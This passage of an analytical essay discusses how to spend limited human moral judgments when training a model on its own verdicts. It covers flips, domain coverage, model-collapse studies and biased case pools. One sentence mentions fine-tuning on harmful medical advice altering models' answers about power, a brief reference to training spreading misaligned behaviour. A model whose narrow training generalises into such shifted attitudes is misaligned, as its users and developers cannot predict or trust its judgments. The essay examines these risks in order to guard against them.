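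### When people reject a new verdict

Suppose version 6 starts answering that parents shouldn't post photographs of their young children online, while 16 of 20 blind judges consider posting them acceptable. The disagreement adds to moral drift, which is defined as departure from human judgment, but it doesn't show that the model is wrong.

The model may have learned a crude rule, such as that nobody may share anything about a person without their consent. Or it may have applied a principle the judges accept, that people should control pictures of themselves, to a group the judges had overlooked.

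There is good reason to presume error when a model trains on its own answers, because this training adds no new experience of the world and no input from the people its verdicts affect. In the experiment with a small Gemma model, it made the model's choices steadier but not better.

The opposite view also has some merit. People improve their morals partly by noticing that their judgments conflict, and a model that compares thousands of its verdicts might detect a conflict that no single judge sees. A panel that shares a prejudice will reject the better answer, as the imagined judges of 1950 would have done on sex between men. And if 12% of a person's answers to a hard question can change within two weeks, one round of labels is a weak reason to treat the question as settled.

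The kidney studies show how hard it is to tell real moral change from noise, even in people. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, about half the participants came to rely more heavily on the features they cared about most. Keswani and colleagues suggest that some may have been tired and taken a shortcut, while others may have worked out what they really thought. Tiredness would be a reason to trust the earlier answers and reflection a reason to trust the later ones, but both produce the same choices. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't settle the question and that researchers need to collect people's reasons.

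One way to do so is to interview the judges. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani and colleagues asked people which features of a kidney patient mattered, built a difficult comparison from two features that each person had named, and encouraged them to explain their choice. A developer could ask the 16 judges why they accept the photographs. If several assumed that only relatives could see them, they misread the case and the developer should discard the label. If they say that a public picture does a child no harm, the developer can check that claim. However, people's accounts of their own reasoning can be inaccurate. Keswani and colleagues found differences between how much weight participants said they gave each feature and how much their choices implied.

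A deliberated second judgment also shows people the arguments on both sides. People tend to defend a position once they have taken it, so the developer can recruit two new panels instead of asking the original judges again. One panel sees only the case. The other also sees the arguments, which are written by people and don't reveal which side the model took. The panel without arguments shows how much answers vary anyway. The two panels' results must differ by about 25 percentage points with 20 people in each, or about 16 with 50 in each, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

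If the informed panel still accepts the photographs, the case for a model error is much stronger. If the panel moves towards version 6's answer, the people who answered quickly probably missed something, though a good argument can also persuade people of something false. If the panel splits, the question is contested and the model should stop treating either answer as obvious.

This takes 40 to 100 judgments per case, so it is practical for only a few cases, such as flips that affect many people or follow a consistent pattern. Until the panels have reported, it is safer to keep the old verdict in use and leave the case out of the next round of training. Waiting can prolong the harm to people if the old verdict was wrong, but the developer can still adopt the new one later. It also prevents a mistaken new verdict from spreading to later versions of the model.

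The developer should also store quick and deliberated answers separately. If it switches from one kind to the other between versions 6 and 7, the measured error rate may jump even if the model's answers haven't changed.

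## Which parts of ethics are left without human judgments

Human labels can constrain a model only in the areas of ethics where the developer asks for them. An area is *human-anchored* if recent human labels still constrain the model's verdicts there. Every rule for choosing which cases people label keeps some areas anchored and neglects others.

The table divides the invented pool of 10,000 cases and 400 flips by domain. For each domain, it gives the expected number of labels under two ways of allocating 200 labels for a new version.

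| Domain | Cases | Flips | Labels from a random sample | Labels from a sample of flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 3,000 | 30 | 60 | 15 |
| Harm to persons | 2,500 | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| Fairness | 2,000 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Loyalty | 1,500 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| End of life | 500 | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Animals | 500 | 110 | 10 | 55 |

The random sample covers 2% of every domain. The flip rule covers half the flips in every domain, but more than half of all flips are in the two smallest domains, end of life and animals. These make up 10% of the pool and get 105 of the flip rule's 200 labels, while honesty and harm to persons make up 55% of the pool and get 25.

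Honesty also has 2,970 agreed cases. If people reject the model's verdict on 5% of them, the domain contains about 150 errors that the flip rule can't find.

Random sampling covers small domains poorly. It selects only about two of the 100 end-of-life flips, too few to tell whether the new version is better on that subject. Even if people accept the model's verdict on all ten end-of-life cases they judge, its true error rate on such cases could be as high as 26%.

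### Five versions later

The imbalance can grow if the developer keeps using the flip rule. Self-training made the small Gemma model's choices steadier without improving its judgment. If something similar happened here, flips in honesty and harm to persons might halve with each new version while the other domains flipped as often as before.

| New version | Honesty labels | Harm labels | Labels in the other four domains |
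|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 10 | 175 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 187 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 193 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 197 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 198 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 950 |

By the fifth new version, people have judged about two cases from domains that contain 5,500. Random sampling would have produced 550 judgments in these domains over the same period.

Settled norms get few human judgments because the model's versions rarely disagree about them. A reference set of settled cases fills this gap, but it contains almost no cases about the end of life or animals, because there are few such cases on which 19 in 20 judges would agree.

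When every version confidently makes the same error, as with the pocketed overpayments in the earlier example, the case doesn't flip either. Random selection finds such cases only in proportion to their share of the pool.

No selection rule can pick cases on a topic that is missing from the pool. Suppose 8% of the questions people ask are about missing topics and the model gets 30% of those wrong. The error rate in the pool is 7.6%, but the rate in actual use is 0.92 × 7.6 + 0.08 × 30, or about 9.4%. Labeling more cases from the same pool won't reveal the difference.

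### Training on the model's failures

Supporters of targeted labels can reply that uneven coverage is a price worth paying if labels on the model's failures teach it the most. The best theoretical support for this comes from Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*. They studied how much outside information a model needs to keep improving when it trains mainly on its own answers. Their procedure repeats four steps:

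1. The current model answers every prompt in the pool k times.
2. A quality check marks each answer as good or bad, and the good ones go into the training data.
3. Prompts without a single good answer go to a *labeler*, which could be a person or any other outside source. At least a share β of the labeler's answers must be good, but nobody has to know which ones.
4. The developer adds the labeler's answers to the training data with a fixed total weight α, and trains the next model on everything collected so far.

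The procedure resembles *boosting*, an older technique that trains a series of weak classifiers, gives more weight each time to the examples that earlier ones got wrong, and combines their votes. Here, the prompts that the model keeps failing get the extra weight. The fixed weight α is divided among the unsolved prompts, so each gets more as their number shrinks, and a good answer from the labeler soon outweighs the bad answers collected earlier.

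The theorem states that the model will eventually answer almost every prompt in the pool well, even if most of the labeler's answers are bad. If ε is the share of bad answers that the developer will tolerate, the number of rounds T must satisfy

T ≥ ln(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1

If one labelled answer in ten is good, the developer wants 99% good answers, and α is 0.01, the formula gives 74 rounds. For a pool of 10,000 prompts, the theorem also requires about 180 attempts at each prompt per round. The proof assumes that the model can reproduce its training data perfectly, which real models do only approximately.

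Amin and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, using school maths problems and short programming tasks. No people took part. The labeler was the original Gemma model, which had a fixed number of attempts to divide among the problems it received. To isolate the effect of focusing, the researchers also ran a version that gave the labeler the same number of problems, chosen at random. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after five rounds.

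| Training data | Maths, training problems | Maths, new problems | Code, training problems | Code, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.0 | 21.9 | 22.7 | 27.4 |
| All the model's own answers | 13.9 | 15.3 | 22.7 | 19.4 |
| Only its correct answers | 49.7 | 37.1 | 62.6 | 32.0 |
| Correct answers, plus labels on failed problems | 57.4 | 44.6 | 69.0 | 32.8 |
| Correct answers, plus labels on random problems | 54.2 | 42.0 | 59.9 | 33.4 |

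Focusing on failures clearly helped on the training problems. It added 2.6 points on new maths problems, but random labels did 0.6 points better on new programming tasks. When the researchers made half of the labeler's answers wrong, focusing led by 1.2 points on new maths problems and trailed by 0.2 on new code. The differences on code are too small to show that random labels generalise better, and Amin and colleagues report no clear winner there. They suggest that the 374 programming problems were too few for the model to learn much that carries over.

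A moral model will mostly handle cases it hasn't trained on, so the columns for new problems matter more. There, the quality check contributed most of the improvement. On maths, training on only the correct answers raised the score by 15.2 points, labelling randomly chosen problems added another 4.9, and focusing the labels on selected problems added the last 2.6.

The theorem assumes an easy, unambiguous check for every answer. For maths and code, a program can run that check. In ethics, the nearest equivalent is a human judgment, and the developer is short of those. Checking one verdict on each of 10,000 cases would take 10,000 judgments per round, 50 times the budget.

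A developer might use the model's own confidence or another AI model as the check. A confident error would then pass, enter the training data as a good answer, gain weight every round, and never reach a person. The theorem assumes this doesn't happen.

It is also doubtful in ethics that the labeler will keep getting a share β of prompts right when only the hardest are left. Amin and colleagues defend this assumption partly by noting that people can rewrite the latest model's nearly correct answers. Judges who supply fresh labels can't do that, because they mustn't see the model's answer.

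### What an imperfect check can do

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied the same kind of loop with a check that makes mistakes. Their theory covers linear regression, in which a model learns the weights that turn inputs into a predicted number. The check has its own estimate of those weights, which may be biased, and accepts a data point if it is close enough to that estimate's prediction.

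In one round, the check removes noisy data but may pull the model towards the check's bias, so the model improves if the benefit of less noise outweighs the harm from that bias. Over many rounds, as the amount of accepted data grows, the model converges on the check's estimate, even if that estimate is wrong. A stricter check only speeds up this convergence.

An invented example shows why early success can mislead. Suppose a scale measures how much deception a model tolerates, and 0 is the right value. The model starts at −5, which is much too strict, and the check is centred on 2, which is slightly too lenient. If each round moves the model 30% of the remaining way toward 2, it goes to −2.9, −1.4, −0.4 and then 0.3. A developer who stopped watching after four rounds would conclude that the check worked almost perfectly, but after ten rounds the model is at 1.8.

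Yi and colleagues found the early gains in real models too. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its own output that a checking model rated most realistic. The images improved a great deal, then levelled off somewhat below the quality of those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. With weaker checking models, the gains stopped early or reversed. A small language model that wrote news summaries also improved and then levelled off, but its check compared each summary with a human reference, so the experiment didn't test a biased check.

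In the theory, a loop without any outside check has nothing to pull it back towards the truth, however much data it generates. Moral judgment is very different from the setting the theory describes, and may have no single right set of weights. Still, a developer who relies on an AI judge for honesty cases should expect the model to drift towards that judge's idea of honesty.

Human labels in one domain might also correct the model in others. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, note that in large neural networks each training example mostly affects the model's behaviour on similar inputs. If so, labels about assisted dying won't do much to correct its judgments about everyday honesty. But Kaplan's fine-tuning on harmful medical advice changed how models answered questions about power, so the effects of training can spread well beyond its subject.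 A developer can't count on either result without testing whether labels in one domain change the model's judgments in another.

Self-training can also widen the differences between domains. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, estimated a Llama model's mastery of skills on school maths problems before and after it trained on accumulated synthetic data. Some strong skills, such as handling money, got stronger, and some weak ones, such as algebra, got weaker, which an average score can hide. The skill scores are rough because a language model assigned the skills to the problems and no expert checked its labels.

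Luo and colleagues then generated new problems aimed at the weak skills and selected those on which the model was moderately uncertain. After five rounds, the Llama model averaged 45.2% on four reasoning benchmarks, compared with 43.2% without the search for weak skills. This is some evidence for tracking each domain separately. But Luo and colleagues deliberately skipped problems on which the model had little uncertainty. They acknowledge that the model may be confidently wrong on some of these and argue that it would learn little from them. That may be sensible for maths training, but in a moral model it would leave confident errors in place.

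The best difficulty may also differ between domains. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, studied a simple classifier with plentiful data and an excellent selector. They proved that keeping the hardest examples works best when the source of the labels is also excellent, and that keeping the easiest works best when the source is poor. In their image-recognition experiments, easy examples were better when the labelling model had learned from 160,000 images, and hard ones were better when it had learned from 1.2 million.

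The result is about which machine-labelled examples to keep, so it applies only loosely to choosing cases for people to judge. Still, it suggests caution in using flips to choose cases about end of life and animals. If the model is weak on those topics, flips will supply mostly hard cases, but the model may need some clear ones first.

### A pool that is biased from the start

The calculations so far assume that the pool of cases fairly represents moral life, but many pools don't, because models write or edit the cases. In the stress test of model specifications, for example, AI models wrote all the scenarios from values that Claude models had expressed.

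Some research datasets cover ethics unevenly. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) uses 307 dilemmas, some written by people and some by GPT-5. Honesty, privacy, autonomy and fairness are common in the 156 dilemmas where a person asks for advice, while safety and security are rarer. Business, healthcare and education dominate the 151 where an AI system has to act.

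*MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, combines existing sources with scenarios written by experts. It also includes longer versions generated with extra complications to make the choices harder. The cases are meant to be morally ambiguous, which suits a test of reasoning. But a developer who used the collection as a pool for choosing cases for human judgment would find almost no cases about settled norms, and even a random sample would consist of dilemmas.

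Human sources have biases too. *Les Misérables* supplied the largest share of the dilemmas that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues took from novels, and compassion was the value that most often conflicted with another. A model trained on these dilemmas would learn about mercy but probably very little about routine business matters such as invoices.

Whoever writes a case also decides which facts go into it. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) gives evidence that people and models notice different things. For each of the 500 public dilemmas in *MoReBench*, philosophers had listed the points that a good analysis should cover. Zhu and Lazar had 11 models write lists for the same dilemmas. They compared the wording of the lists on all 500, then picked the 100 dilemmas where the human lists seemed to contain the most points that the models had missed. GPT-5.4 read those lists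 in full, and Zhu and Lazar counted a point as unique to one side only if the wording comparison and GPT-5.4's reading agreed.

Across the 11 models, this left 2,542 points found only in the human lists and 5,748 found only in the models' lists. The table gives the main categories, with each category's share of the column total in brackets.

| Kind of point | Only in human lists | Only in model lists |
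|---|---|---|
| Consequences, harm or benefit | 917 (36%) | 878 (15%) |
| Practical wisdom or framing | 542 (21%) | 2,559 (45%) |
| Limits of one's knowledge | 285 (11%) | 829 (14%) |
| Duties, rights or autonomy | 237 (9%) | 397 (7%) |
| Duties that come with a role | 176 (7%) | 173 (3%) |

The models mostly added advice about reasoning well, such as presenting both sides fairly and linking the argument to the conclusion. They also made more unique points about deception or manipulation (185 compared with 23 from the philosophers). The philosophers made more points about effects on careers, money or reputation (152 compared with 85) and on institutions or the public (198 compared with 135).

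Zhu and Lazar see the results as good news about models, and the lists by three leading models captured 84–89% of what the philosophers had written. But the comparison has weaknesses. GPT-5.4 helped decide which points were unique, and its own lists had the highest ratio of model-only to human-only points. A smaller version of GPT-5.4 sorted the points into categories.

The study also compared analyses of existing cases and didn't ask anyone to write new ones. It's reasonable to suspect that the same habits would affect case writing. A model that seldom thinks about someone's reputation at work will seldom write a story where it is at stake, and judges can't weigh a fact that isn't in the story. The overlap between the lists suggests these gaps would be modest for the kinds of dilemma that both sides already consider.

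### What the remedies cost

The simplest fix is to reserve a share of each version's labels for random cases, as suggested earlier, and use the rest for flips. A stronger fix is a minimum per domain, which draws a set number of random cases from every domain. The table shows both fixes applied to the invented pool, with the number of randomly drawn cases in brackets.

| Domain | 200 on flips | 100 random, 100 on flips | 20 random per domain, 80 on flips |
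|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 15 (0) | 37.5 (30) | 26 (20) |
| Harm to persons | 10 (0) | 30 (25) | 24 (20) |
| Fairness | 40 (0) | 40 (20) | 36 (20) |
| Loyalty | 30 (0) | 30 (15) | 32 (20) |
| End of life | 50 (0) | 30 (5) | 40 (20) |
| Animals | 55 (0) | 32.5 (5) | 42 (20) |

The even split gives every domain at least 30 labels without anyone having to define the domains, because random cases fall mostly in the large domains and flips mostly in the small ones. Honesty keeps its 30 random labels even if its flips disappear. The split covers agreed cases in the small domains poorly, since people judge only about five random cases on end of life and five on animals.

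The minimum per domain fixes this but makes the estimate of the overall error rate less precise. If error rates are similar across domains, its 120 random labels estimate the overall rate only about as precisely as 91 labels drawn from the whole pool. Even if people accept the model's verdict on all 20 labels in a domain, the error rate there could still be as high as 14%. To rule out an error rate of 5% or higher in all six domains, the developer needs 59 labels without an error in each, or 354 in total.

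In practice, a language model will also have to sort 10,000 cases into domains, and it may misplace the ones it is worst at interpreting. Requiring a minimum number of human labels for honesty doesn't guarantee any for cases about keeping an overpayment, since they could be a small part of that domain.

Both designs leave more than the 47 flip labels needed to compare two versions in the earlier example. If a rater gives the settled answer only 80% of the time, the comparison needs 134 labels, more than either design leaves, so the developer has to combine the flips from several versions or buy more labels.

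The random share also allows a fair estimate of the error rate. Farquhar and colleagues show that when a rule gives some cases no chance of selection, the weighted estimate is too low by the number of errors in those cases divided by the size of the pool. In the earlier example, sampling only flips would put the new version's error rate at 2.8% instead of 7.6%. They solve this by choosing a case at random with a small probability and following the selection rule the rest of the time.

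Labeling only a very small share of cases at random isn't enough. If 20 of the 200 labels go to randomly chosen cases, there is a 37% chance that none of them lands on one of the 480 errors on agreed cases. When one does, it counts for about 500 cases and adds roughly five percentage points to the estimate. With 100 randomly chosen cases, each such error adds about one point.

Developers might also want to use these weights in training, so that the model learns from a fair picture of the pool even though its labels are lopsided. Farquhar and colleagues tested this. Their preferred weight for the m-th labelled case is

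v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1]

where N is the size of the pool, M is the number of labels, and q is the chance that the rule had of picking that case at that step. A case that the rule was unlikely to pick gets a large weight. If every remaining case had the same chance, all the weights equal 1.

Training on weighted data improved linear regression models, but it gave similar or slightly worse results with neural networks of about 80,000 parameters that classified small images. The weights did still correct the estimate of the networks' error. Farquhar and colleagues explain that a flexible model fits its training data too closely, which makes its error look too low, while a sample full of hard cases makes the error look too high. The two biases partly cancel, so removing one leaves nothing to offset the other.

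A large language model fine-tuned on a few hundred labels is more like the neural networks than the regression, so reweighting probably won't restore balance in training. Reweighting could also magnify human mistakes. With 20 random labels and 180 on flips, each random label on an agreed case would weigh about 225 times as much as a label on a flip, so one careless answer about honesty could outweigh all the labels on flips. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the weights for evaluation, where they take almost no computation. For training, it looks safer to keep the domains reasonably balanced when choosing the labels than to correct the imbalance afterwards.

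None of these measures adds a missing topic. To add one, people have to write cases or supply them from their own lives. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) shows that researchers can collect such cases. It introduces a set of real-world dilemmas, each with a topic and the spread of people's judgments. But people who post their problems online aren't a cross-section of the public, so the developer would also need to ask carers, farmers or shop workers about the decisions they face.

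Writing cases takes more work than judging them. If writing one good case takes as long as judging ten, 50 new cases use up the equivalent of 500 labels, or two and a half versions' worth. Expert writers are more expensive still. For *MoReBench*, researchers recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of whom had doctorates. The developer can reuse the new cases for many versions by keeping them out of the training data.

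It's cheaper to find out which topics the pool lacks before paying people to write cases on them. The developer can take 100 recent requests at random, with users' permission, and ask a person to sort them into the pool's topics, which requires no moral judgment. If 3% of all requests fit none of the topics, there is a 95% chance that the sample will include at least one such request.
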